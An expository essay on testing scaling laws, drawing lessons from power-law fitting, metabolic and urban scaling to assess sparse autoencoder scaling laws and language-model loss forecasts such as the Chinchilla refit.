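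Choosing between two equally good fits matters most for extrapolation. Clauset and colleagues give the example of forecasting large, rare events such as major earthquakes. For solar flares, the power law had a p-value of 1.00, the best possible score, but a power law with a cut-off fitted clearly better and predicts fewer extreme flares. The blog Three-Toed Sloth (2012) objects to disaster scenarios that extend a pure power law for flares, because the data support one only weakly.

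### Scale-free networks and approximate laws

Network scientists have long disputed how strict such tests should be. A network is scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law, so that a few hubs have far more links than most nodes. For about twenty years, many researchers considered this pattern nearly universal. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Broido and Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks from many fields. They sorted the networks into six categories, from "strongest" to "non-scale-free" (as listed in *Adversarial Attacks to Scale-Free Networks*, 2020). Few counted as strongly scale-free, and 43 percent showed neither direct nor indirect evidence of the pattern.

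Critics replied that the definition was too strict for real networks. According to *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), Voitalov and colleagues allowed deviations among nodes with few links and concluded that scale-free networks are "definitely not rare". The paper also warns that standard maximum-likelihood methods can wrongly reject a power law when observations depend on one another, as the link counts of neighbouring nodes may. It instead tests whether smaller samples of a network deviate from a power law as theory predicts for finite systems, and finds that this holds for many networks. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) proposes a looser formula with a correction term, partly because a piece of a perfectly scale-free network is not itself perfectly scale-free.

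Clauset and colleagues accepted that an approximate power law is sometimes enough. For example, an engineer planning internet capacity may only need to know that very large files are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The exact form of the distribution may matter more to a researcher who wants to infer how the network grew.

### Metabolic rate and body mass

As a rule of thumb, a scaling relation should form a roughly straight line on a log-log plot over at least two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) on both axes. The relation between an animal's mass, M, and its basal metabolic rate, B, the rate at which it uses energy at rest, easily meets this standard. It has the form B = cM^α, but researchers have argued for decades about the exponent α.

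Animals at rest lose heat mainly through their surface, and surface area grows as the 2/3 power of volume, so a natural guess is that metabolic rate grows as the 2/3 power of body mass. *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* (2014) traces this idea to 1839 and the first check, on dogs, to 1883. In 1932 Max Kleiber found an exponent closer to 3/4 in data on 13 species of mammals, and 3/4 became the accepted value. For a thousandfold increase in mass, an exponent of 3/4 predicts a metabolic rate 1.8 times as high as an exponent of 2/3 does.

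In 2001, Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, treated 2/3 as the default and asked whether the data were strong enough to reject it. For 398 species of birds they were not, since the exponent was 0.666. For mammals, the answer depended on which species they included:

| Heaviest mammals included | Species | Exponent | 99 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
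| 1 kg | 276 | 0.662 | 0.608 to 0.716 |
| 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 | 0.636 to 0.700 |
| 100 kg | 381 | 0.698 | 0.668 to 0.727 |
| 3,670 kg | 391 | 0.710 | 0.684 to 0.737 |

For species up to 10 kg, the data are consistent with an exponent of 2/3 and rule out 3/4. With all 391 species, the interval excludes both. The exponent also changes with size in Kleiber's data, from 0.667 for the five species under 10 kg to 0.754 for the eight heavier ones. Some of the classic evidence was also weaker than it looked. Dodds and colleagues found that 32 values in a much-cited 1945 list of 67 mammals were not raw measurements, and that most of these came from equations fitted earlier.

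Kolokotrones and colleagues later found significant curvature in the data for mammals, according to *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate*. On logarithmic axes the line gets steeper as mass increases, which would explain why studies of small mammals found slopes near 2/3 and studies of large ones found slopes near 3/4. But measurements of free-living mammals complicate this explanation, because their average slope was close to 2/3 even though they covered a similar range of masses and also seemed to curve. Part of the apparent curvature may come from aquatic mammals, which can lose heat faster in water and so sustain a higher metabolic rate.

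The 3/4 law also had a well-known theory behind it, in which West, Brown and Enquist derived the exponent from the branching networks that carry nutrients through the body. But their full equation gives exactly 3/4 only in the limit of very large animals. For smaller ones it predicts a higher exponent, while the mammal data show a lower one, as *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (2026) explains. Other researchers have since refined the theory to account for the curvature. But Glazier argues in *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law* (2022) that hundreds of studies showing systematic variation in the exponent have undermined the idea of a single law.

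Within a range of masses that researchers have measured, a fitted line still predicts typical metabolic rates reasonably well. But a line fitted to mammals under 10 kg predicts rates that are too low for many larger mammals, and this would have been hard to foresee from the small mammals alone.

### Economic output and city size

A power law can appear to fit data very well even when the evidence for it is weak, as it does for cities. Bettencourt, West and their collaborators reported that a city's total economic output grows faster than its population. Shalizi reanalysed the 2006 output of 366 American metropolitan areas and found the same exponent, 1.12, so a city with twice the population of another would have about 9 percent more output per head. The fit had an R² of 0.96.

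Most of that fit comes from the simple fact that more people produce more in total. Shalizi calculated that R² would be 0.94 even if output per head had nothing to do with city size. When he fitted output per head directly, R² fell to 0.24. He then compared the power law with other curves by fitting each to part of the data and predicting the rest:

| Curve for output per head | What it implies for ever larger cities | Prediction error |
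|---|---|---|
| Power law | growth by the same percentage with every doubling | 0.234 |
| Logarithmic | endless but slowing growth | 0.236 |
| Logistic | growth that levels off | 0.232 |
| Flexible smooth curve | no fixed formula | 0.231 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, and all four curves are off by about a quarter for a typical city, but their forecasts for a much larger city would differ widely. Shalizi also generated artificial data from the logistic curve and fitted a power law to them. The fit again gave an exponent of about 1.12 and an R² of 0.96, so those numbers cannot establish that the real data follow a power law.

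The curves are hard to tell apart because output per head varies by a factor of only 5.2 between the richest and poorest cities. Shalizi found the same problem with the claim that people walk faster in larger cities. The walking speeds came from 15 cities, towns and villages and ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 metres per second. The researchers who collected the data plotted a logarithmic relation, and Bettencourt and colleagues later replotted the data as a power law. Both curves fit.

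Output per head fails the rule of two orders of magnitude on both axes, but any relation this shallow would fail it too. With an exponent of 0.12, population would have to vary by almost 17 orders of magnitude for output per head to change by a factor of 100. A shallow relation therefore needs other evidence. Shalizi says that distinguishing the curves would take either many more cities or much less scatter around the trend. If repeated training runs give nearly the same error, the scatter is small and even a narrow range can reveal a bend.

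Part of the dispute is about causes. When Shalizi added the shares of four specialist industries, such as finance and professional services, to a model for the 133 cities with complete data, the effect of population fell to almost exactly zero. In *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013), Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn call this kind of explanation a "redundant exercise" because, they argue, larger cities have more specialized industries as a result of their size. Shalizi finds it implausible that adding people to a city would automatically change its industries. Inequality within cities may also contribute. In *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities*, removing the top 10 percent of earners in each Swedish labour market reduced the income exponent by 31 percent, and removing the most productive 10 percent of companies reduced the productivity exponent by 60 percent.

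If Shalizi is right, an existing city's population can help predict its output, but not how growth would change that output. Teams that train autoencoders can test the effect of dictionary size directly, by changing it and holding everything else fixed. They lose this advantage when they compare subject models that differ in several ways at once.

Even with the right curve, assumptions about scatter can change the exponent. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) fitted five models to each of 15 city datasets. All five models assumed that the average follows a power law, but they differed in how far they assumed cities scatter around it. Twelve of the datasets were incompatible with every model. By comparing the models with one another, the researchers still classified the measured quantity as growing in proportion to population in four datasets, faster than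 population in four and more slowly in three, and left four undecided.

For cinema attendance in European cities, the usual least-squares fit gave an exponent of 1.46, which suggests that people in large cities go to the cinema much more often. When Leitão and colleagues let the scatter vary with city size, the model fitted better and the exponent fell to 1.00, meaning that city size had no effect on attendance per person. Least squares on logarithmic axes gives a small town as much weight as a large city. Half of Brazil's population lives in 201 of its 5,565 municipalities, so the small ones dominate the fit. For AIDS infections there, a model that weighted every municipality equally gave an exponent of 0.61, while one that weighted every person equally gave 1.04. A scaling law for autoencoders has the same weakness if most of the runs are small, because those runs dominate the fit but the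 forecast extrapolates from the largest ones.

### A checklist for scaling relations

Clauset and colleagues' recipe cannot be applied unchanged to a curve of error against dictionary size, but its main ideas can. Together with the disputes over animals and cities, they suggest six checks:

1. Range. Count the orders of magnitude that the data cover on each axis, and compare them with the distance to the forecast. If the law has a floor, the range that matters on the vertical axis is that of the reducible error, which depends on where the fit places the floor.

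2. Rival forms. Fit other plausible curves, including versions with and without a floor, and compare their errors on data left out of the fit. Then compare their forecasts at the size that the plan depends on. If the forecasts agree there, the planner doesn't need to know which form is right.

3. Residuals. Plot the gaps between the measured and fitted values against size. Under a good law they show no trend. When Dodds and colleagues imposed an exponent of 3/4 on mammals under 10 kg, the residuals had a correlation of −0.42 with mass, and the correlation disappeared at an exponent of about 0.665. A trend among the largest sizes is especially worrying, since that is where the forecast begins.

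4. Uncertainty. Refit the law many times on resampled data and report the spread of the forecasts as well as that of the exponent. This spread covers only errors in the data, and the true uncertainty is larger if the formula may be wrong. Shalizi's artificial logistic data gave power-law exponents between 1.10 and 1.15 in 95 percent of simulations, even though no power law had produced them.

5. Mechanism. Look for a theory that predicts the form of the curve on independent grounds, and test something else that it predicts, as biologists did with the curvature in metabolic rates. Clauset and colleagues recommend turning to such arguments when the data cannot separate rival forms.

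6. Larger-scale holdout. Leave the largest cases out of the fit and predict them. Leaving out cases at random, as in ordinary cross-validation, mostly tests predictions between sizes that the fit has already covered. The holdout should also extend about as far beyond the fitted data as the planned forecast does.

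## Do the sparse autoencoder laws pass these tests?

The sparse autoencoder laws describe their own data closely, but other curves fit almost as well and give very different forecasts. Some checks are impossible because the necessary information is missing. Gao and colleagues, O'Neill and colleagues and Peter and Søgaard report no error bars on their exponents, no repeated runs with different random seeds, and no test in which they predicted the largest dictionaries from smaller ones. Zaher and colleagues cross-validate by leaving out layers and sparsity levels, but not the largest dictionaries. The four papers do report the following:

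| Fit | Rival forms tried | Evidence that the curve fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | the same law without a floor | the floor "substantially improves" the fit, with no figures |
| O'Neill and colleagues | none | R² above 0.93 |
| Zaher and colleagues | three other formulas, at six layers | residuals inspected by eye, and a score for each formula |
| Peter and Søgaard | none | R² of 0.978 |

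### Range

The plot by Gao and colleagues shows that the joint law for GPT-4 was fitted to errors from about 0.3 to 0.6, so the largest is only about twice the smallest. Dictionary size varies by roughly a factor of ten. The reducible error at any one sparsity level covers a narrower range than the total. At k = 32, it falls from 0.308 with 16,384 latents to 0.220 with 131,072.

The joint law therefore fails the rule of thumb that data should span two orders of magnitude on both axes. However, no feasible experiment could meet that standard on the vertical axis. With a width exponent of 0.163, cutting the reducible error by a factor of 100 would require a dictionary about 12 orders of magnitude larger, which is nearly 20 quadrillion latents when starting from 10,000. The compute law would need data spanning 24 orders of magnitude of compute, but its data span only four.

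As with economic output in cities, the law is so shallow that it would be unfair to reject it just because the data span a small vertical range. A better test is whether the bend that separates two rival formulas is larger than the scatter between runs. The horizontal range still matters, because doubling the number of orders of magnitude it covers makes the bend about four times as large.

For the GPT-4 law at k = 32, the middle of the curve lies 0.35 percent below a straight line if the data cover a factor of 8 in dictionary size, and 1.4 percent below if they cover a factor of 64. The second half of the rule, which requires two orders of magnitude in dictionary size, is therefore reasonable. A fully trained series from 16,000 to 1 million latents would nearly meet it.

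### Rival forms

The table compares the GPT-4 law at k = 32 with a pure power law drawn through two of its points, at 16,384 and 131,072 latents, which lie near the two ends of the fitted data.

| Latents | Law with a floor | Pure power law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.507 | 0.507 | none |
| 46,341 | 0.459 | 0.461 | 0.4 percent |
| 131,072 | 0.419 | 0.419 | none |
| 1.05 million | 0.356 | 0.346 | 3 percent |
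| 16.8 million | 0.299 | 0.268 | 10 percent |
| 1.07 billion | 0.250 | 0.183 | 27 percent |

Between the two chosen points, the curves never differ by more than 0.4 percent. But at a billion latents, the pure power law predicts an error of 0.183, while the law with a floor predicts 0.250. The pure power law's prediction drops below that floor of 0.199, the limit on error at any size under the other law, at about 420 million latents. A planner who wanted an error of 0.19 at this sparsity level would conclude from the pure power law that it takes a large budget, and from the other law that it is impossible.

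Gao and colleagues initially expected no floor, because an arbitrarily large autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. They added one after finding that the fit was clearly worse without it. But an extra term always improves a fit to the same data, and they do not report how large the improvement was.

The evidence for a floor probably comes mostly from the higher values of k. At k = 512, the law bends by about 1 percent between 16,384 and 131,072 latents, three times as much as at k = 32. The joint fit uses one formula for the floor at all values of k, so the data at high k help to set the floor at low k. This makes good use of limited data if the formula is right. But on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that the trends break down at k = 512 and that error becomes much less sensitive to dictionary size. GPT-4's activations presumably have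 many more dimensions, so k = 512 may not cause this problem there, but if it does, the flattening would look like a floor.

O'Neill and colleagues report the error of every autoencoder they trained on text embeddings, so rival curves can be compared directly. One natural rival to the power law is a logarithmic curve, in which each doubling of the dictionary removes the same amount of error instead of the same percentage. Both curves have two parameters. The results form eight series, one for each combination of two text collections and four sparsity levels. When both curves are fitted to the four smaller dictionaries in each series and used to predict the error of the largest, each curve is closer in four of the eight series, and each misses by 1.4 percent on average.

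This is a mild test because the largest dictionary is only a third larger than the next largest. The curves soon diverge for larger dictionaries. For the machine learning abstracts at k = 64, a logarithmic curve through the smallest and largest dictionaries reaches zero error at about 1.8 million latents, where a power law through the same points gives 0.048. The logarithmic curve must fail somewhere before that, because error cannot be negative. But the measured errors do not show which curve is better between the largest dictionary and that size.

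Zaher and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, using Google's public autoencoders for Gemma 2. At six layers with three or more usable dictionary sizes, they compared the power law with a floor against three other formulas, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The law with a floor scored best at five of the six layers and was competitive at the sixth. Two of the other formulas allow the error to keep falling towards zero, one through a second power law and the other after a temporary plateau. The comparison is therefore evidence for a floor, or at least for a flattening that lasts through the measured sizes.

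### Two floors for one layer

The compute law's floor for GPT-4 is 0.09, far below the joint law's 0.16 to 0.20. Either different training conditions or weak evidence could explain the gap. Different conditions could easily produce different errors at a given dictionary size, but they explain different floors less convincingly. With unlimited compute, the dictionary can be any size and fully trained, so both floors describe the same limit at the same sparsity level.

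The sparsity levels may well have differed, since Gao and colleagues don't state one for the compute law. The compute law gives an error of 0.24 near the top of its range, where the dictionaries have roughly ten million latents. The joint law, extended to that size, gives 0.31 at k = 32 and 0.24 at k = 128. A partly trained autoencoder should not have a lower error than a fully trained one of the same size, so if the joint law still holds at that size, the compute runs must have used a k of about 128 or more. But the difference in sparsity explains only a small part of the gap, because the joint law's floor is still 0.177 at k = 128.

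A more likely explanation is that the data only weakly determine the floor. A fit with a lower floor and a lower exponent can give nearly the same curve within the measured range. A curve that matches the published compute law at both ends of its range passes 2.6 percent below it in the middle if the floor is 0.16, and 1.5 percent above it if there is no floor. Scatter of 1 or 2 percent, or a few unusual runs at one end, could therefore change the fitted floor a lot.

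The two laws also differ in their exponents. The compute needed for full training grows as about the 1.65 power of dictionary size, so the joint law at k = 128 implies an exponent of at least 0.13 for error against compute, while the published exponent is 0.084. The law with the lower floor also has the lower exponent, as one would expect if a lower exponent can offset a lower floor in the fit. A planner should treat the floor for this layer as uncertain over at least the range 0.09 to 0.20.

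### Residuals and excluded runs

Gao and colleagues do not publish residuals, but they mention that the smallest models are off the trend in the compute law. Small runs often behave differently, and leaving them out can be sensible, just as a statistician may fit a power law only above a lower cut-off. But the choice of cut-off can change the exponent, as it did for metabolic rates in mammals. Gao and colleagues do not say whether they included the off-trend runs in the fit or what rule they used to decide.

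The errors of the largest autoencoders depend on another extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues searched for the best learning rate on small autoencoders and extended the trend to large ones. If the trend was slightly wrong, the large autoencoders' errors are higher than they could have been, and the curve would flatten as if it were approaching a floor. The joint law has a similar weakness. Training stopped when improvement fell within some tolerance, so a large dictionary that was still improving slowly would have stopped too early.

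The compute law also depends on how the team found its frontier, the lowest error at each compute budget. A team that tries many settings at small budgets and few at large ones will get closer to the true optimum at small budgets, which again makes the curve too flat. Batch size and gradient clipping (a limit on how far one training step can change the autoencoder) affected the compute law substantially but had little effect on error after full training. The joint law therefore describes the activations better than the compute law, which partly reflects one team's training setup.

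Zaher and colleagues inspected the residuals of the fits that included a floor and saw no obvious pattern in dictionary size or sparsity. Before fitting, though, they removed data points that were inconsistent with the law. One filter removed dictionaries with higher error than smaller ones, and another removed points where the exponent was implausible or where error fell faster as dictionaries grew. At the six layers, 193 of 212 points passed all the filters. Most of the removed points came from the two largest sizes, about 524,000 and 1 million latents.

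There was a good reason to remove these points, because under any law of this family, a larger dictionary cannot have a higher error at the same sparsity level. Google also trained its largest dictionaries less in proportion to their size, so they were the furthest from fully trained. But removing points that break a law makes its residuals look better, and these points were at the sizes where a forecast would begin. The clean residuals support the law for well-trained dictionaries of moderate size. At the first two layers of Gemma 2 9B, even the dictionary with 128,000 latents had a higher error at k = 50 than the one with 16,000, so a planner who applied the law to these training runs would have expected error to fall with size when it actually rose.

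### Uncertainty

The laws come without error bars, so a reader cannot tell whether an exponent of 0.163 means 0.16 to 0.17 or 0.10 to 0.25. Gao and colleagues call their individual fits noisy, especially for GPT-4. Repeating the training runs with different random seeds would measure the scatter, and would take little compute for small dictionaries.

The errors reported by O'Neill and colleagues give a rough idea of the scatter. In their astrophysics series at k = 128, the error for the dictionary with 6,144 latents is about 4 percent above a straight line between its neighbours on logarithmic axes. The other series are smoother, but some also deviate by a percent or more. Gao and colleagues trained on far more data, and their scatter may be much smaller. It would have to be no more than a few tenths of a percent for their data to separate the two curves at k = 32 over the range in the table.

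The choice of formula adds more uncertainty than scatter does. For three layers of Gemma 2 2B at k = 50, Zaher and colleagues found width exponents between 0.12 and 0.23 when they assumed no floor, and between 0.38 and 0.40 when they included one. The two sets of fits used nearly the same data, but halving the reducible error would take a dictionary 20 to 320 times as large under the first and about 6 times as large under the second. Error bars calculated under either assumption would not have covered most of this difference.

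### Eight parameters and three dictionary sizes

Peter and Søgaard extended the joint law to predict what happens when someone cuts a trained dictionary down to its most important latents. Their formula adds a variable g, the number of latents kept, to the full dictionary size n and the sparsity level k:

L(n, k, g) = exp(−3.60 + 0.69 ln k + 0.19 ln n + 0.08 ln g + 0.02 ln k ln n − 0.10 ln k ln g) + exp(−2.13 − 0.13 ln k)

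The law has eight fitted parameters and an R² of 0.978 on logarithmic scales. The data come from twelve autoencoders, covering three dictionary sizes at four sparsity levels each. Measuring each autoencoder at many values of g produces many more data points, but points from the same autoencoder are not independent because they share the same latents. Peter and Søgaard fitted the law to validation data, which is text that the autoencoders had not trained on. This does not test whether the formula can predict an autoencoder that was left out of the fit.

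When all latents are in use, g equals n, and the terms that involve dictionary size combine into (0.27 − 0.08 ln k) ln n. The reducible error falls as the dictionary grows only if this bracket is negative, which requires k to be above about 29. Below that, the formula implies that a larger dictionary is worse. The width exponent is 0.08 ln k − 0.27:

| k | Width exponent, eight-parameter law | Width exponent, GPT-4 joint law |
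|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.05 | outside the fitted range |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.163 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.192 |
| 128 | 0.12 | 0.221 |
| 256 | 0.17 | 0.250 |
| 512 | 0.23 | 0.279 |

The formula may give the wrong sign for some of the data, depending on what k means for the smaller dictionaries, which the paper leaves unclear. Peter and Søgaard list sparsity levels of 64, 128, 256 and 512 active latents out of 65,536, and they keep the ratio of active to total latents constant when they compare dictionary sizes. If k is always the listed number, its lowest value is 64 and the sign is right throughout the data. If k is the number of latents actually active, it falls to 16 in the smallest dictionary, where the sign is wrong.

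The published coefficients are rounded to two decimal places, and at k = 64 this rounding alone allows a width exponent anywhere from 0.01 to 0.11. The formula also conflicts with one of the paper's own comparisons. It implies that, for a fixed number of kept latents, cutting down a larger dictionary always gives a higher error. But Peter and Søgaard found that the best 16,000 latents of their largest dictionary reconstructed better than a dictionary of 16,000 trained from scratch.

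An R² of 0.978 is compatible with all of this because most of the variation comes from k and g, which cover much wider ranges than n. Training length may also have weakened the effect of dictionary size. All the autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens, while Gao and colleagues needed between 0.6 and 8 billion to finish training dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The formula may still help someone decide how far to cut a dictionary of one of these sizes, but it gives very little information about how error would fall in a larger one.

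### Mechanism and larger-scale holdout

Nobody derived the exponents or floors of these laws before fitting them. Gao and colleagues proposed an explanation for the floor only after seeing signs of it in the data, and they write that they do not fully understand it. Such an explanation may be correct, but it needs to predict something new before it can support extrapolation.

A larger-scale holdout would be a more direct test, and OpenAI came close to having one. At k = 32, the two curves in the table differ by 10 percent at 16.8 million latents, far more than the expected scatter. Gao and colleagues plotted the best checkpoint of an unfinished dictionary of this size next to the joint law. But the error of an unfinished run is only an upper limit on the error after full training. An error below the law's prediction could count against the law, while a higher error would not rule out either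 curve.

Even a smaller test, training a dictionary of 1 million latents to completion, would help. It would take about 30 times the compute of training one with 131,072 latents. The two curves differ by 3 percent at 1 million latents, and repeating a few of the smaller runs would show whether that difference is larger than the chance variation between runs.

### Good enough for the next run

Defenders of the laws can point out that several teams found similar exponents with different models and autoencoder designs, but the agreement between Gemma 2 and GPT-4 is weaker than it looks. Zaher and colleagues compare their exponent at k = 50, measured five-sixths of the way through Gemma 2, with the one OpenAI found at the same relative depth in GPT-4. Theirs is within about 0.03 of OpenAI's 0.181. However, OpenAI's exponent describes the error above a floor, while the Gemma 2 exponent assumes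 no floor. If the floor isn't separated out, the GPT-4 law has an average slope of only about 0.10 at this sparsity level over the measured sizes, compared with about 0.15 for Gemma 2.

The fits do agree roughly on how fast the total error falls as the dictionary grows. Across GPT-4, Llama-3.1 8B, the text embeddings and the three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the slope is between about 0.09 and 0.23, so each doubling of the dictionary lowered the error by roughly 6 to 15 percent at a fixed sparsity level. This holds whichever formula is right, because it describes only the measured runs and doesn't depend on whether the error has a limit. It does require adequate training, as the first layers of Gemma 2 9B show.

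Such a local description is often enough for someone tuning the next run. At 262,144 latents, twice the largest size in the GPT-4 comparison above, the law with a floor predicts an error of 0.395 and the pure power law predicts 0.393. The difference is too small to affect a choice of dictionary size or training length, and a poorly chosen learning rate could easily raise the error by more than that. Once the run finishes, the team can refit the curve with the new result before taking the next step.

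## How well have extrapolated scaling laws predicted larger models?

Language-model training has the longest record of extrapolating from small runs to large ones. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to decide how to build a large one. Training the large model then tests the forecast. Developers usually forecast the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text. The usual formula, like the laws for sparse autoencoders, has a floor and one or more power-law terms. Its loss forecasts have often been within a few percent for models up to about ten times larger than those in the fit. Forecasts of the floor, the best way to allocate a budget, and performance on particular tasks have been much less reliable.

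### GPT-4's loss

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of smaller models trained with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

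Four orders of magnitude is a long way to extrapolate, but the smaller runs in OpenAI's plot cover roughly six. OpenAI published neither the curve's coefficients nor the prediction error, so outsiders cannot check how many other curves would have fitted the same runs. One success is also weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail, since companies have little reason to publish the failures. OpenAI warned that some abilities were hard to predict. On one task, scores had been getting worse as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

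### How to divide a compute budget

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used scaling laws to find the best split and reached different answers. According to Zhao and Ren's *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute in Kaplan's study and as the 0.50 power in Hoffmann's. With 100 times the compute, a developer following Kaplan's result would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text, while one following Hoffmann's would increase both tenfold. Early developers who relied on Kaplan's result trained their models on too little text.

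Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, credit Porian and colleagues with tracing the gap to a few choices of method. These include whether to count the embedding parameters (which store a vector for each token), how slowly to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune the training settings separately for each model size. All of them distort the results for small models most. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the gap in two-layer models by changing whether they counted the embedding parameters.

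Small runs can mislead even within one study. Zhao and Ren fitted power laws to different subsets of Hoffmann's own runs:

| Runs in the fit | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| 221 runs with up to 4 billion parameters | 0.67 |
| 205 of these, without the runs with the highest loss | 0.56 |
| 228 runs of all sizes, without the runs with the highest loss | 0.48 |

A team that had only the smaller runs would have come close to Kaplan's answer. The fit with the exponent of 0.67 still predicted the loss of the 24 larger models with an average error of 2.0 percent, so an accurate loss forecast does not show that the fitted exponents are right. Dropping the high-loss runs improved the exponent but did not clearly improve the loss forecast. The average error fell from 1.9 to 1.3 percent on the 23 larger models that passed the same filter, but rose from 2.0 to 2.3 percent on all 24.

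### An interval fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. One of them was to fit a single formula to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor on the loss. Under this formula, the best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent.

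In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered data for 245 of the Hoffmann team's training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published plot. They excluded five outliers, refitted the formula and got an exponent of 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. Their 80 percent interval is therefore about 50 times as wide as the one Hoffmann's team published. An interval as narrow as the published one would have required some 600,000 training runs.

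The cause was that Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting errors of the runs instead of adding them up. This made the value so small that the optimizer, the program that searches for the best coefficients, stopped too early, both in the main fit and each time the team refitted resampled data to measure the uncertainty. The coefficients barely moved from their starting values, so they looked far more certain than they were. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the extraction more precisely and finds an interval about 0.045 wide, centred near 0.50. It also reproduces the original narrow interval by using a common shortcut, starting each resampled fit from the finished one instead of from scratch.

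Inside the range of the data, the faulty fit is hard to tell from the corrected one. Putting the same model sizes into both formulas gives these losses:

| Parameters and tokens | Hoffmann's fit | Besiroglu's refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 | none |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.92 | 1.97 | 3 percent |
| 1 trillion and 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 | 5 percent |
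| unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 | 7 percent |

The two fits imply very different ways to split compute between parameters and training data, however. At Chinchilla's scale, the faulty fit puts the optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit puts it at about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with how the team trained Chinchilla. A compute allocation can therefore be badly wrong even if the loss forecast behind it is off by only 3 percent.

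Rounding also caused errors. Hoffmann's paper gives β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. OpenAI's joint law for autoencoders has similarly rounded coefficients, so rounding alone is likely to add some error when the law is extrapolated.

### How far a law from small models reaches

Lourie and colleagues tested how far scaling laws fitted to very small models can be extrapolated. They fitted their laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 and 134 million, and tested them at 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit. The forecasts were accurate, but only after an unusually thorough search for good training settings. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated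 poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

The search had to be this thorough because small models are sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A team that tries 16 random combinations at each size has about a 27 percent chance of missing that range with the smaller model and about a 0.5 percent chance with the larger one. Poor tuning therefore raises the losses of the smallest models most, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic. OpenAI's autoencoder laws may have the opposite problem, with the largest autoencoders tuned worst.

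Beyond about one order of magnitude, the forecasts became unreliable even with good tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor. Longer forecasts depend more on the floor, and small models provide little information about it because their losses are still far above it.

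The assumption about floors can even change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared language models that differ in where they place their normalization layers, which keep activations at a steady scale. The pre-norm design was better at the sizes they tested. The post-norm design appeared to overtake it at some larger size when they let each design have its own floor, but not when they assumed a shared one. They chose pre-norm because it did better near the tested sizes and was easier to tune.

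### Many fits to the same data

Most software for fitting scaling laws returns one set of coefficients. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for others, using four published series of language models and a five-parameter law like Hoffmann's. For each series, they started from the standard fit and looked for fits that matched the data at least as closely. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

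Some of this spread comes from imperfect optimization, since the standard fits scored 2 to 180 percent worse than the best possible fit. But better optimization does not remove the spread. On an artificial series, two fits that scored within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75 in compute.

To find the full range of forecasts, Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the possible coefficients into boxes and calculate the best score that any fit in each box could achieve. They discard a box if even that score is too poor, and otherwise split it into smaller boxes and repeat. This gives a guaranteed highest and lowest forecast among all fits within a chosen tolerance and range of coefficients. The guaranteed method required too much computation for the five-parameter laws, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from an ordinary search, and the true spread is at least that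 wide.

These factors correspond to small differences in loss. According to Besiroglu's refit, 14 times Chinchilla's compute would lower its loss by only about 3 percent, and 146 times by about 5 percent. The curves are so shallow that slightly different loss estimates can imply very different compute budgets.

The same happens with autoencoders. The pure power law for GPT-4 predicts a certain error at k = 32 and 16.8 million latents. Under the law with a floor, reaching that error would take about ten times as many latents and, if training tokens keep growing at the measured rate, about 40 times the compute.

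One of the four series comes from *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*, the report on a 2026 project by Held and colleagues. A successful forecast does not remove the ambiguity either, because the small runs may also have been compatible with other curves that would have been wrong.

### More parameters, worse forecasts

A more flexible formula can fit existing training runs better but predict larger ones worse. Zhao and Ren tested this on Pythia, a public series of language models from the research group EleutherAI. They fitted three formulas to the five smallest models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the loss on a word-prediction test for the models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. They used two versions of the series, one trained on the original text collection and one on a copy with duplicates removed.

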